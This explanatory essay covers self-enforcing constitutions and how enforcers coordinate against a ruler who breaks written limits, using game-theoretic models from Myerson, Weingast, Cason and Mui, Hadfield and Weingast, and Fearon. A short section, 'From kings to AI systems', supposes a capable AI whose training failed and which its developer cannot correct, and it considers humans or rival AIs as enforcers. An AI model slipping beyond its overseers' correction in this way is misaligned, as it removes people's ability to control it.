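# Self-enforcing constitutions and the problem of coordinating to punish rule-breakers

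## Why a ruler would obey a written limit

A constitution is self-enforcing when its limits on power hold without an outside authority to impose them. Every party strong enough to break the limits does better by keeping them, usually because it expects the others to resist together if it breaks them. Economists and political scientists developed the idea mainly in the late 1980s and the 1990s, to explain why some governments respect property, courts and election results while others ignore similar written rules. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), a study of seventeenth-century England, gives a standard definition: the major parties to a constitutional bargain "must have an incentive to abide by the bargain after it is made".

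A government needs soldiers, tax collectors and judges to protect people's property and safety, but it can also use them to take people's property and lock them up. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 to be repaid. They had an agreement with the king, but he could dismiss the judges who might have upheld it.

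A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay, and North and Weingast accept that medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts. Concern for reputation tended to weaken in wartime, when a king who might lose his throne this year cared little about his credit next year. It also weakened when a better source of money appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate there on a larger scale.

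Writing the limit into a constitution does not obviously help. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) traces this doubt to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that a sovereign who can repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him. James Madison, one of the main designers of the United States Constitution, worried that a list of rights would create mere "parchment barriers". He wrote to Thomas Jefferson in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed the people as well as the government, and they wanted to suspend habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention), "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus in 1861.

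### Adding a guardian

Klochko and Ordeshook argue in *Toward a General Theory of Constitutional Design* that appointing an enforcer does not by itself explain why a ruler would obey a constitution. If the enforcer stands outside the constitution, as a ruling oligarchy might, the constitution does not bind it. The enforcer is then the real ruler, and its own obedience still has to be explained. If the constitution creates the enforcer, as it might create a supreme court, something must keep the court within its powers. The explanation is circular if that depends on the legislature or the president, whom the court is there to restrain.

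Lawyers often explain a ruler's obedience by pointing to the courts. Levinson thinks this only raises the question of why a ruler would obey a court, and quotes another legal scholar, Matthew Stephenson, who asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

The economist Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes up a problem from the Roman satirist Juvenal. If guards need guards, and those guards need guards too, enforcement seems to require an endless supply of them. Hurwicz was more hopeful than Juvenal. He said that some guardians are honest and have the standing to keep others honest. Guardians can also watch one another in a circle, with guard 2 watching guard 1, guard 3 watching guard 2, and guard 1 watching both the treasure and guard 3. Where officials are elected, voters can oversee all of them.

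These solutions are not equally convincing. Some guardians are honest, but relying on them assumes the good behaviour we are trying to explain. The circle of guards works only if each guard's watching succeeds, and three guards could defeat it by agreeing to split the treasure. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. This ended when higher officials, many of them with career ambitions, set up a sting. Voters are more promising because nobody has to order them to protect themselves. But many voters have to act at once to remove an official, and the official has to expect trouble if he ignores the result.

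### Expected resistance

The explanation in this literature starts from the fact that rulers need other people to fight for them, collect taxes and carry out orders. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) uses a model to show that this dependence gives even an autocrat reason to accept limits.

Myerson's ruler collects an income R per unit of time. Challengers arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and to beat them he needs captains, who will fight only if they expect him to pay them afterwards. Once he has won, he is tempted not to pay. If the captains have no contact with one another, the others will not hear when he cheats one of them, so he loses only that captain's support. The captains foresee this, so he can credibly recruit only a limited force.

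Now suppose that the captains meet regularly at a court, and that one captain's complaint destroys the trust of all of them. A ruler who cheats can still keep all of R, but only until the next challenger arrives and defeats him. If he discounts future income at rate δ, cheating is worth R/(δ + λ) to him. He pays his captains as long as ruling with their support is worth at least this much. Myerson also proves that a ruler without such a court would gain from being able to keep more captains than he can credibly promise to pay, so he has an interest in creating a court even though it could bring him down.

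Myerson's limits protect the ruler's active supporters but may do nothing for the general population. The wider theory applies the same reasoning to larger groups. A transgression is an act that violates a limit, and the enforcers are the people whose joint resistance would make it fail. A limit holds when the ruler expects a transgression to provoke enough joint resistance to leave him worse off. This depends on whether the enforcers would act together.

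### What acting together requires

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because, when everyone else does it, a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a crash. Driving on the left is also an equilibrium. Klochko and Ordeshook stress that almost any complex social situation has a great many equilibria, including some that leave nobody better off than before.

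Hurwicz warned that economists who treat every equilibrium as self-enforcing tend to count only the legal moves. A candidate who loses an election can ask for a recount, which is legal, or call in the army, which is not. A constitution is self-enforcing only if obeying it remains the better choice when illegal moves are also considered.

Two tenants considering a rent strike over a broken boiler can illustrate the kind of problem that enforcers face. If both withhold the rent, the landlord mends the boiler, which is worth £40 to each. If only one does, the landlord penalises that tenant, who loses £60. If neither does, nothing changes. Suppose instead that the landlord has vanished and the tenants must pay for the repairs themselves. Every £100 that either tenant spends brings each of them £70 worth of extra warmth.

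| One tenant's choice | If the other takes part | If the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the rent strike | +£40 | −£60 |
| Stays out of the strike | £0 | £0 |
| Pays £100 for repairs | +£40 | −£30 |
| Does not pay for repairs | +£70 | £0 |

The rent strike is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Acting together is best for everyone, but acting alone is worse than not acting. A tenant who thinks the other will join with probability p expects 40p − 60(1 − p) from striking, which is positive when p is above 0.6. Both striking and neither striking are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the tenants believe about each other.

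The shared repair is a prisoner's dilemma. Each tenant is £30 better off not paying, whatever the other does, although both would rather both pay than neither. Being confident that the neighbour will pay therefore gives a tenant no reason to pay. For both to pay, an outside party has to change the payoffs, or the tenants have to face the same choice repeatedly, so that each can punish the other later for not paying.

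Writers on self-enforcing constitutions mostly treat resistance to a ruler as a coordination problem, like a rent strike, in which each party wants to act only if enough others do. This assumption may not hold in a crowd of a million, where one more protester hardly changes the outcome and a person who would benefit from a successful uprising anyway may prefer to stay at home. It probably fits best where there are few enforcers and each one's support can affect the outcome, as with the factions of a parliament or the units of an army.

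If the outcome depends on people's beliefs, something has to align those beliefs. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) used the term "focal point" for the option people converge on because each expects the others to pick it. He showed people a map and asked where they would go to find a partner who had the same map but whom they could not contact. Seven out of eight chose the bridge, according to Colwell. The bridge works as a meeting place if it stands out to both people and each is confident that it stands out to the other, even if another place would be better.

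That confidence depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. For example, if a manager emails a warning to ten employees and hides the list of recipients, all ten know about the danger but none can tell whether anyone else does. If the list is visible, each can count on the others having received the same warning. According to the university course slides *Focal points* (2005), Schelling's idea requires that all the players perceive the signal, that it be unambiguous, and that each player know the others have perceived it. In Myerson's court, even the unexplained absence of one courtier can serve as such a signal.

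Finally, a threat is credible if the person making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Parents who threaten to cancel a family holiday are rarely credible, since they would lose the holiday too. Enforcers have the same problem because resisting a ruler would also hurt them. A ruler who thinks they will back down when he breaks a written limit has no reason to obey it.

### How the theory developed

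Schelling wrote mainly about bargaining and limited war. The political theorist Russell Hardin applied the idea to constitutions in a 1989 essay, "Why a Constitution?". He argued against the tradition of treating a constitution as a contract, because a contract has a third party, usually the state, to enforce it and a constitution does not. Hardin described the founding of a constitution as "a massive act of coordination", which then creates conventions that people keep because others keep them. When he restated the argument in *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014), he emphasized the difficulty of changing established rules. Most people go along with the existing rules because doing so serves their interests better than trying to move everyone to new ones, and it matters little whether they ever consented.

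This also suggests why people put up with rules that favour somebody else. Klochko and Ordeshook give the example of two people who must each choose A or B every day. One prefers that both choose A and the other that both choose B, but a mismatch is bad for both, so the person who prefers B may still go along with A. Similarly, they think it matters little whether the House of Representatives has 435 members or 345, and that leaving the number unspecified would have been far more dangerous. But a group that would be no worse off if the rules broke down has no such reason to comply, and the Southern states that left the Union in 1861 evidently thought they were in that position.

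In the same year as Hardin's essay, North and Weingast argued that the English settlement after the revolution of 1688 held partly because the Crown faced a credible threat of removal, as two earlier kings had lost their thrones. They argued that it also held because Parliament agreed to give the Crown enough money to make compliance attractive.

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski asked why political parties that lose elections accept defeat. He later explained his argument in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* with a coin toss in which the winner gets more than half of a pie and the loser gets the rest. The loser may still prefer waiting for another toss to fighting, and the winner may prefer tossing again to provoking a violent revolt. This account doesn't explain why a country should hold elections instead of tossing a coin. According to Good Authority's *Why do election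 losers accept their losses*, the argument also implies that a democracy resting on such expectations becomes fragile when a powerful group decides to stop complying.

In *Constitutional Stability*, Ordeshook (1992) adopted Hardin's view as a better explanation of how constitutions become self-enforcing, and combined it with an argument for devices such as the separation of powers, two legislative chambers and the executive veto. He even counted the American Civil War as a success of the constitution. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) modeled how citizens police a government as a formal game. His main addition was that citizens differ in ways that make it hard for them to agree on a common response without help, and a ruler can exploit those differences.

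Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, group Przeworski and Ordeshook with Weingast's own paper in a single line of work. They describe the rule of law as a feature of an equilibrium rather than of any particular court or document. This would help explain why two decades of efforts to build it in poor and transition countries have largely failed. They concede that they do not yet know how to create such an equilibrium where none exists.

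### From kings to AI systems

The question of why the powerful would obey a written limit now applies to AI systems too. Developers write rules for their models, and one of them, Anthropic, calls its document a constitution. Training is supposed to make a model follow the rules of its own accord. If training fails, and the model is so capable that its developer cannot correct it, the rules need enforcers, just as a king's promises did. Humans could cut off the system's resources or shut it down. Rival AI systems could also refuse to help it, and might be better placed to stop it.

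## The game between a ruler and two groups

The landlord in the rent strike treated both tenants alike, but a ruler can also take from one group and pay the other not to resist. Weingast included this option in his model of how citizens police a government. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a version of his game with small whole-number payoffs, which make it easy to follow.

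The players are a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler moves first. He can leave both groups alone, take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. Each group sees what he has done and then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. The transgression fails only if both resist.

If the ruler takes nothing, he has 6 and each group has 8. Taking from a group costs it 6 but brings him only 3, because the seizure destroys the other half. When he divides the groups, he passes 1 of those 3 to the group he spares. Resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works. If both resist, they keep their property, so each ends up with 7 and the ruler gets nothing. The table gives the payoffs in the order ruler, A, B.

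| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes from nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A, shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from B, shares with A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

The three players' payoffs total 22 when the ruler takes nothing, 19 when he successfully takes from one group and 16 when he successfully takes from both, so he gains less than the groups lose.

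### Taking from both groups

If the ruler takes from both groups, A can accept the loss and keep 2. If A resists, it gets 7 when B joins in and 1 when B does not. If A thinks B will resist with probability p, resisting is worth

7p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 6p

This is more than 2 when p is above 1/6. B faces the same choice, so the two groups are in a stag hunt. Cooperation is easier here than in the rent strike, where a tenant had to be 60 per cent confident that the neighbour would join. A failed attempt leaves a group only 1 worse off, while a successful one leaves it 5 better off, so a fairly small chance that the other group will join is enough. But if each group is convinced that the other will do nothing, both will do nothing.

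The ruler has to guess how the two groups will respond. If he thinks they will both resist with probability q, taking from both is worth 12(1 − q) to him. When q is above 1/2, that is less than the 6 he gets by taking from neither. Taking from one group and sharing with the other is worth 8(1 − q), which is less than 6 when q is above 1/4, so a lower probability of resistance is enough to deter him from this option.

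p and q differ because A only has to estimate how likely B is to resist, whereas the ruler has to estimate how likely both groups are to resist. Suppose everyone thinks that each group has an even chance of resisting, independently of the other. The ruler then puts the chance of joint resistance at 1/4 and expects a payoff of 9 from taking from both. But A and B each think the other has a 1/2 chance of resisting, well above the 1/6 that makes resisting worthwhile, so both resist and he gets nothing. The groups can avoid a fight only if the ruler knows they are ready to resist.

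### Taking from one group and paying the other

Now suppose the ruler takes from A and gives 1 to B, which leaves B with 9. If A does not resist, B's resistance would fail and leave B with 8. If A does resist, B could join in and defeat the ruler, but would end up with 7. B is therefore better off accepting the transgression whatever A does. A expects this, and resisting alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1, so A also accepts and the ruler gets 8.

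This is divide and rule. If the game is played once and B cares only about its own payoff, the ruler can be sure that the victim and the beneficiary will not resist together. The 1/4 threshold no longer protects anyone, and the ruler has no reason to accept 6 when he can safely get 8.

The groups' willingness to resist together still protects one of them. If they would resist when the ruler took from both, he does better to take from only one. Taking from both gives him an expected 12(1 − q), while taking from one gives him a safe 8, so he switches to divide and rule once q is above 1/3.

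Cason and Mui find three equilibria in the single-round game, leaving aside strategies that involve choosing at random. In one, the ruler takes from both groups, expecting no joint resistance. In the other two, he takes from only one group, A or B, and neither group resists. Taking from neither group produces the largest total payoff but is not an equilibrium.

The groups might try to solve this by promising in advance to defend each other. Before they know which of them the ruler will choose, both should favor this. If each is equally likely to be the victim, divide and rule gives each an average of 5.5, while always resisting together would give each at least 7. But once B learns it is the beneficiary, keeping the promise would reduce its payoff by 2. If both groups are purely self-interested and the game lasts a single round, A has no reason to believe the promise, so it should make no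 difference.

In a single round, B would stay out even without a bribe. If the ruler gave B nothing, B would still get 8 by staying out and 7 by helping A. Since B is indifferent to what happens to A, that difference is enough, and the bribe only adds to B's reason for staying out. The size of the bribe matters more when B has to think about the future.

A defendant facing several plaintiffs can also use this tactic, offering them different settlements so that they drop their claims for less than the claims are worth together. Some airlines used the tactic when they imposed concessions on particular unions through the bankruptcy courts. Several unions responded by forming a joint organization, Airline Workers United.

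### Repeating the game

Weingast addresses this problem by having the same players play the game repeatedly. B may then defend A today because it may need A's help later. How much this matters to B depends on its discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. If d is 0.9, B values a payoff of 10 in the next round as much as a payoff of 9 now. d can also account for the chance that there will be no next round.

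Weingast gives the players trigger strategies, in which one act by another player can permanently change their behaviour. The ruler takes from neither group as long as both have resisted every past transgression. If either group has ever accepted one, he takes from both in every later round. Each group resists any transgression, including one aimed only at the other group, as long as the other group has always resisted too. A group permanently stops resisting once the other group has accepted a transgression.

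To see whether B would follow this plan, suppose that the ruler breaks the rules and takes from A. B expects A to resist. If B joins in, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round, because the ruler goes back to behaving himself. Adding up all the later rounds, each discounted by one more d than the last, makes this worth

7 + 8d/(1 − d)

If B accepts the transgression, it gets 9 now and 2 in every later round, because the ruler takes from both groups and A no longer helps. This is worth

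9 + 2d/(1 − d)

Defending A is at least as good when 6d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which means that d must be at least 1/4.

The other players also have reason to follow the plan. A is better off resisting with B than giving in. A ruler who transgresses gets 0 in that round instead of 6, so he leaves both groups alone and they never have to resist.

A discount factor of 1/4 is very low, and almost any group that expects to be around next year should meet it, but the threshold depends on the payoffs. B sacrifices 2 now to avoid losing 6 in every later round, so the threshold is the immediate sacrifice divided by the sum of the sacrifice and the later loss per round, or 2/(2 + 6). If the ruler gave B almost all of the 3 he took from A, the sacrifice would rise to nearly 4 and the threshold to nearly 0.4. If he kept the original bribe but resisting reduced B's payoff by 4 instead of 1, the threshold would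 be 5/11, or about 0.45. A real ruler with an army could impose far larger losses on a group that resists.

B can have a reason to defend A even if the game does not go on forever. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, self-interested players will not cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Here the ruler will certainly take from somebody in the last round, but B gets 9 if he takes only from A and 2 if he takes from both. Expecting 9 after defending A and 2 after deserting it can be enough to make B defend A in the round before. Cason and Mui apply a general theorem by Benoit and Krishna to show that the ruler can leave everyone alone until the second-to-last round.

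### Why repetition may not help

The trigger strategies can make a ruler's restraint self-enforcing, but restraint is not guaranteed because the repeated game has many other equilibria.

In one equilibrium, the ruler takes from A and shares with B in every round, regardless of what has happened before. The groups would resist together only if he took from both. Defending A would not change later rounds, so B accepts its payoff of 9 each time. A cannot win by resisting on its own. The ruler gets 8, and would get only 6 by taking from neither group or 0 by taking from both. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, however patient they are. The ruler could also take from both groups in every round, with each group accepting this because it expects the other to accept it.

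Patience therefore makes the good outcome possible, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to expect it. The groups still need a reason to settle on defending each other, and a written rule may provide one.

The trigger strategies also depend on a beneficiary who accepts a transgression soon becoming a victim. If the ruler instead keeps paying B, B gets 9 in every round, the highest payoff a group can get in this game. B could get at most 8 in any round by defending A, so it would not defend A however patient it was.

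We can put a number on how suspicious B has to be. Let b be the probability that, once B has accepted, the ruler takes from both groups forever, and suppose that otherwise he keeps paying B forever. B then defends A when

d ≥ 2/(1 + 7b)

If betrayal is certain, the threshold is 1/4, as before. If the chance of betrayal is a half, the threshold rises to about 0.44. If the chance is 1/7 or less, even a group that cares about the future almost as much as the present will take the money. A ruler who is loyal to his friends is therefore more dangerous to A than one who betrays everyone. B has some reason to suspect the ruler, since the ruler in Myerson's model was tempted to cheat his captains in the same way.

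### Retaliating against a beneficiary

Cason and Mui object that Weingast considered how the groups could use the history of the game to help each other, but not how a ruler could use it to punish a beneficiary who resists. They describe a ruler who takes from A in the first round and shares with B. If B accepts, the ruler keeps taking from A. If B resists, he takes from B in the second round and shares with A. If A then accepts, he keeps taking from B. He stops only if A resists too, which means both groups have resisted in both rounds.

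A purely self-interested B never resists such a ruler, since it can get 9 in every round by doing nothing. More surprisingly, the ruler may also deter B from resisting when B would like to see him defeated.

Cason and Mui consider groups that may give up some of their own payoff to stop the ruler because they dislike seeing him profit from a transgression. Suppose the ruler's success against A bothers B as much as losing 3 would. Being a beneficiary is then worth 6 to B rather than 9, while resisting is worth 7 if A also resists and 5 if A does not. B should now resist if it thinks A is more likely than not to resist. B's sense of fairness turns the divide-and-rule game back into a stag hunt, although the groups could still fail to act together, and A may not know that B feels this way.

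With retaliation added and a discount factor of 0.9, accepting the transgression in every round is worth 60 to B. If B resists, A will resist with it in the first round, because A is the victim. If A would later return the favour, B gets 7 in each of the first two rounds and 8 in every round after that, which is worth about 78. If A cares only about itself, it takes the ruler's money in the second round and B becomes the permanent victim. B then gets 7 in the first round, 1 in the second and 2 in every round after that, which is worth about 24. B should therefore resist only if it thinks the chance that A would return the favour is at least about two in three.

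If the ruler gave up after his first defeat, B would not need this confidence. It would get 7 and then 8 in every later round, for a total of 79, whatever A was like. Retaliation can therefore keep even a public-spirited and patient group from acting, because the outcome depends on the character of the group it is rescuing, which it can't be sure of.

This changes how a successful constitution would look from the outside. The ruler never transgresses in Weingast's equilibrium, but in the one Cason and Mui describe he always tries, and the groups may have to defeat him twice before he stops. Each group has to see the other give up a payment to learn that the other can be trusted. In Cason and Mui's laboratory, leaders did tend to turn on beneficiaries who had resisted.

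The ruler can retaliate only if he can tell who resisted and remains in power. He can usually identify a province or an army, but one person in a crowd may be able to hide. In this game, he loses one round's income when both groups resist but returns in the next round, like a king who keeps his throne after failing to collect a tax. If the groups removed him for good, B would have nothing to fear from him, although it might have to worry about his successor.

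### Mobutu and the unpaid bribe

In their 2004 article *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier argued that divide and rule let Mobutu Sese Seko plunder the Congo, which he ruled from 1965 to 1997. In Cason and Mui's summary, such tactics let rulers follow policies that are very harmful to society without facing an effective challenge. The three economists considered this an important cause of underdevelopment.

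In their model, the ruler waits until one group proposes removing him, then taxes that group heavily and gives the proceeds to the group whose help it needs. With the payoffs above, he starts by taking from both groups and collects 12. If A calls for resistance, he stops taking from B and pays B out of what he takes from A. B then has 9 and does not want to join A. A expects this, so it never calls for resistance.

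The ruler can go on collecting 12 without ever paying the bribe. Divide and rule keeps the groups from uniting, but this would be hard to see from outside because both groups suffer equally. An observer might conclude that they were simply failing to organize.

The ruler must, however, have money available when he needs it. Acemoglu and his co-authors argued that foreign aid and income from natural resources make the strategy easier, because they give the ruler money to buy off opponents. They also expected the strategy to work better when the opposition is short-sighted. Similarly, in Weingast's game, a beneficiary with a low discount factor takes the payment because it gives little weight to the future.

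### Whether the threats are worth carrying out

All these strategies depend on credible threats. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, considers a ruler who threatens to punish disobedient elites. If one of them disobeys anyway, the ruler has to decide whether to punish him. If punishing him would leave the ruler worse off than doing nothing, the elites can ignore the threat.

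The same test applies to A's threat to abandon B permanently if B ever takes the ruler's money, and in one sense the threat passes. Once everyone expects the groups to stop resisting, resisting alone would only reduce A's payoff from 2 to 1. The trigger strategies therefore remain an equilibrium even after someone deviates from them.

But if the groups can talk while the ruler is taking from both of them, they could agree to forget the past and resist together. Each would have 7 instead of 2 in that round, and 8 in later rounds if the ruler went back to respecting them. Abandoning B forever would hurt A just as much as B. If B expects A to see this and forgive it immediately, B can take the ruler's money today and rejoin A tomorrow, so the threat of abandoning B no longer protects A.

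A does not need to punish B forever. Suppose the groups fail to resist for one round after B deserts A, then return to the old arrangement. B gains 2 by deserting but loses 6 in the next round, so it will defend A if its discount factor is at least 1/3, slightly above the 1/4 needed when the punishment is permanent. A must still be willing to pass up one chance of successful resistance and lose 5, but that seems much more believable than a promise to suffer indefinitely.

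The ruler's threats are easier to believe because he often gains by carrying them out. Under the trigger strategies, he responds to B's desertion by taking from both groups, which earns him 12. B mainly fears his greed, which is real. Retaliating against a beneficiary that resisted earns him 8 if the new beneficiary accepts, the same as he got from dividing the groups the first time, and nothing if both groups resist again.

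Ertürk argues that elites can use this to weaken the threats they dislike. A ruler can punish one rebel much more easily than many at once. If each member of the elite expects the others to defy an unwelcome order, each also expects the ruler to find it too hard to enforce, and so is more willing to defy it. Elites can likewise strengthen a threat by complying with orders that serve them all, such as an order to punish someone who breaks ranks. The ruler is therefore powerful when he does what the elites want and much weaker otherwise.

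It would not work against every ruler. Leniency also harms the ruler, since small acts of defiance can spread if he ignores them. If that harm rises faster than the harm he suffers from punishing, he will become stricter as defiance grows, and the elites should expect him to. Ertürk leaves reputation out of the model for simplicity. A ruler who expects more challenges may accept a loss in putting down this one so that people believe his next threat, and A may abandon B for a round for the same reason.

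## How a clear rule tells people when to resist

In the games so far, everyone could see when the ruler had broken the rules. Real rulers usually leave room for doubt. Suppose a king at war demands a loan from a city's merchants at low interest and does not say when he will repay it. Some merchants will call this theft and others an emergency measure. A merchant who is sure it is theft may still pay, because he does not know whether the others agree and he would suffer for resisting alone.

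Suppose that a ruler faces five enforcers, any four of whom can stop him, and that the law forbids "unreasonable" taxes. Each enforcer judges a new tax to be a breach with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of them do so is

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.53

Suppose instead that the law forbids any tax above 10 per cent. This is a bright-line rule, so almost everyone can recognise a violation without interpreting anything. If each enforcer recognises a breach with probability 0.95, the chance that at least four do rises to about 0.98. In the earlier game, a ruler who took from both groups doubled his income if he succeeded and lost all of it if he failed. A 53 per cent chance of resistance would only just deter him, but a 98 per cent chance easily would.

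These figures assume that everyone who sees a breach resists, which is too optimistic. An enforcer who sees a breach can succeed only if at least three of the other four see it too. The chance of that is about 65 per cent under the vague law and about 99 per cent under the bright-line rule. If failure would be bad enough that resisting makes sense only with a better than 70 per cent chance of success, nobody will resist under the vague law, even when all five privately think the ruler has broken it.

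A limit can work without being the best one. A cap of 9 or 11 per cent might be fairer, but if enforcers each defend the cap they prefer, they will not act together when the ruler sets a tax of 10.5 per cent. A published cap of 10 per cent gives them a focal point. Limits can also be unwritten, as in the United Kingdom, which relies largely on unwritten conventions.

### What a bright line leaves out

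A ruler can respond to a bright-line rule by doing something it does not cover. Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2023), in *Missing Discussions*, give the example of a religious law that sets a 10 per cent tax on certain goods but does not fully specify how the ruler may spend the money. He can charge the 10 per cent and spend the revenue on himself.

In their model, some rulers share the majority's interests and others do not. If the law covers an issue, citizens know which policy is right for them. If it does not, they cannot tell whether the ruler has cheated them, so they never revolt and a self-serving ruler does what he likes. Dividing power between two rulers can help, because a bad policy then goes through only if both are self-serving. But divided government is slower and more expensive.

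To see how these remedies interact, suppose that half of all rulers are self-serving, that self-serving rulers disagree with the majority on half of all issues, and that the threat of revolt deters them wherever the law is clear. If the law covers 20 per cent of issues, a single ruler makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, and a second ruler reduces this to 10 per cent. If the law covers 80 per cent of issues, a second ruler only reduces wrong decisions from 5 to 2.5 per cent, which may not be worth the delay.

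Gitmez and his co-authors use this to explain why Muslim thinkers between the seventh and eighteenth centuries apparently did not develop a tradition of arguing for institutional limits on rulers. These thinkers worried about tyranny and knew much of Greek political philosophy. But Islamic law covered far more of public policy than religious law did in Greece, Rome or Christian Europe, so revolt against a ruler who broke the law may have seemed a good enough remedy. The history partly fits this explanation, since one historian counted a violent incident every 7.4 years in the Caliphate and every 16.7 years in Byzantium.

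But the two empires differed in many other ways. Other scholars have argued that Muslim rulers relied on slave soldiers instead of local elites, which left those elites with little bargaining power. The frequent revolts also suggest that a clear law often failed to deter rulers, even if it helped people recognise when rulers had broken it.

### Why enforcers would defend a rule they did not choose

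Enforcers also need a reason to defend the particular line the law draws. Hadfield and Weingast study this with a model of two buyers and a seller who have no government to enforce their contracts. The buyers could also represent citizens who want to restrain a sovereign.

In each period, the seller can do things that benefit the seller but may harm a buyer. Each buyer has their own standard for which of these acts breach the contract, and nobody else can observe it. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to deal for one period, and only the threat of losing both buyers is enough to deter a breach. The buyers see everything the seller does, but they cannot consult each other, so neither knows whether the other thinks a particular act deserves a boycott.

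A public body can solve this problem by sorting acts into breaches and non-breaches. Hadfield and Weingast call it a classification institution, borrowing the idea from computer programs that sort spam from other email. It has no police and cannot fine anyone. It works if both buyers boycott the seller whenever the institution finds a breach, and if this is common knowledge among the buyers and the seller.

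The public standard will rarely match either buyer's private one. A buyer may have to join a boycott over something she does not mind, and put up with something she does. Suppose that complete protection would be worth £20 a month to her, that a boycott costs her £30, and that her discount factor is 0.75. If the standard forbids a share s of the harm she wants to prevent, its protection from next month onwards is worth

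20s × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 60s

If she would lose this protection by staying out, she should join when 60s is at least 30, so the standard must forbid at least half of the harm. If it forbids less, she stays out, and the other buyer alone cannot deter the seller, so each buyer has a veto. A standard that gives privileges to one buyer will probably lose the support of the other, which is why Hadfield and Weingast expect a workable standard to apply generally.

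The standard must also be stable. If it has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing each month, her effective discount factor falls to 0.6 and its protection is worth only 30s. She would then join only if the standard forbade everything she minded.

Hadfield and Weingast derive several other familiar features of law from the buyers' need to predict what will count as a breach. If the standard contradicts itself, buyers may follow different parts of it, so someone must have the authority to resolve the contradictions. In medieval Iceland, an official called the Law Speaker did this. Whoever resolves them must reason impersonally, because buyers cannot predict rulings that depend on whom the judge likes. Buyers must also be able to present evidence and arguments, because nobody can list every harm in advance, and a buyer who suffers an unforeseen one will want a chance to show that the existing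 rules cover it.

Legal philosophers have long listed similar features, often because they considered them fair or essential to law. In this model, the features give a buyer a reason to join a costly boycott. She could tolerate some uncertainty about the rulings if she only had to predict them for herself. But she also needs the other buyer and the seller to make the same prediction and to expect her to make it, so there is much less room for error.

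Sometimes no standard will work. The buyers' private standards may differ too much, the official may take bribes, or the transactions may be too complicated to classify consistently. Even a well-designed new law can fail if people are unsure whether others will follow it or stick to an old custom.

### Courts as announcers

A court can help enforcers even when it has no power over the ruler. Suppose the law against unreasonable taxes stays as vague as before, but a court recognises a breach 90 per cent of the time and all five enforcers follow its rulings. They then resist together 90 per cent of the time instead of 53 per cent. Judges can coordinate the people who are able to stop the ruler, which partly explains why people with guns would submit to a court.

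Relying on a court also gives the ruler a single target. If he captures it, all five enforcers may take its silence as a sign that he has broken no rule. When the Federalist Party lost power in the United States in 1801, it tried to entrench itself in the judiciary. As Levinson recounts, the victorious Republicans repealed the Federalists' judiciary law, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission.

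*Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) gives a more recent example. In 2017, courts blocked President Trump's order barring citizens of seven countries from entering the United States, and the government complied without challenging the ruling in the Supreme Court. But it kept pursuing the policy, and the Supreme Court upheld a revised version in June 2018.

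Naqvi and his co-authors focus mainly on the officials who have to carry out unlawful orders. In their model, an official who refuses such an order risks punishment only if the government persists in breaking the law. If the government returns to legality, the law prevents it from punishing the refusal. Officials who expect the government to back down are therefore more willing to refuse. Their refusals make the violation less rewarding and give the government a reason to back down, so the expectation can be self-fulfilling.

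The model assumes that everyone can clearly see a violation. Naqvi and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealization and cite legal scholars who think clear violations are the exception when a constitutional system decays. A government that can stretch the meaning of a rule may never give its officials an obvious moment to refuse.

### Elections as a signal

Courts can rule only on disputes that reach them, and citizens may know little about how the government treats anyone else. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) shows how elections could help. In his model, a ruler receives an amount v in each period, divides some among the citizens and keeps the rest. Citizens give something up to protest, and the ruler loses power if enough of them do so.

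Suppose first that everyone can see who gets what. If the ruler is supposed to give the citizens a total of X, he can keep v − X in every period, or take all of v once and lose his position. With a discount factor of d, he keeps to the agreement when

(v − X)/(1 − d) ≥ v

X can therefore be at most dv. If d is 0.9, citizens can secure up to 90 per cent of the total by threatening to revolt, provided each gets enough to make protesting worthwhile.

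This arrangement can fail if each citizen sees only her own share. The ruler can withhold one citizen's share, and when she protests alone, nobody else knows why. He can then do the same to everyone else. Other citizens could treat a lone protest as a call to revolt, but in a large country they would probably never hear of it. Fearon proves that if a protest needs more than one person to be visible, every peaceful equilibrium leaves the citizens with nothing.

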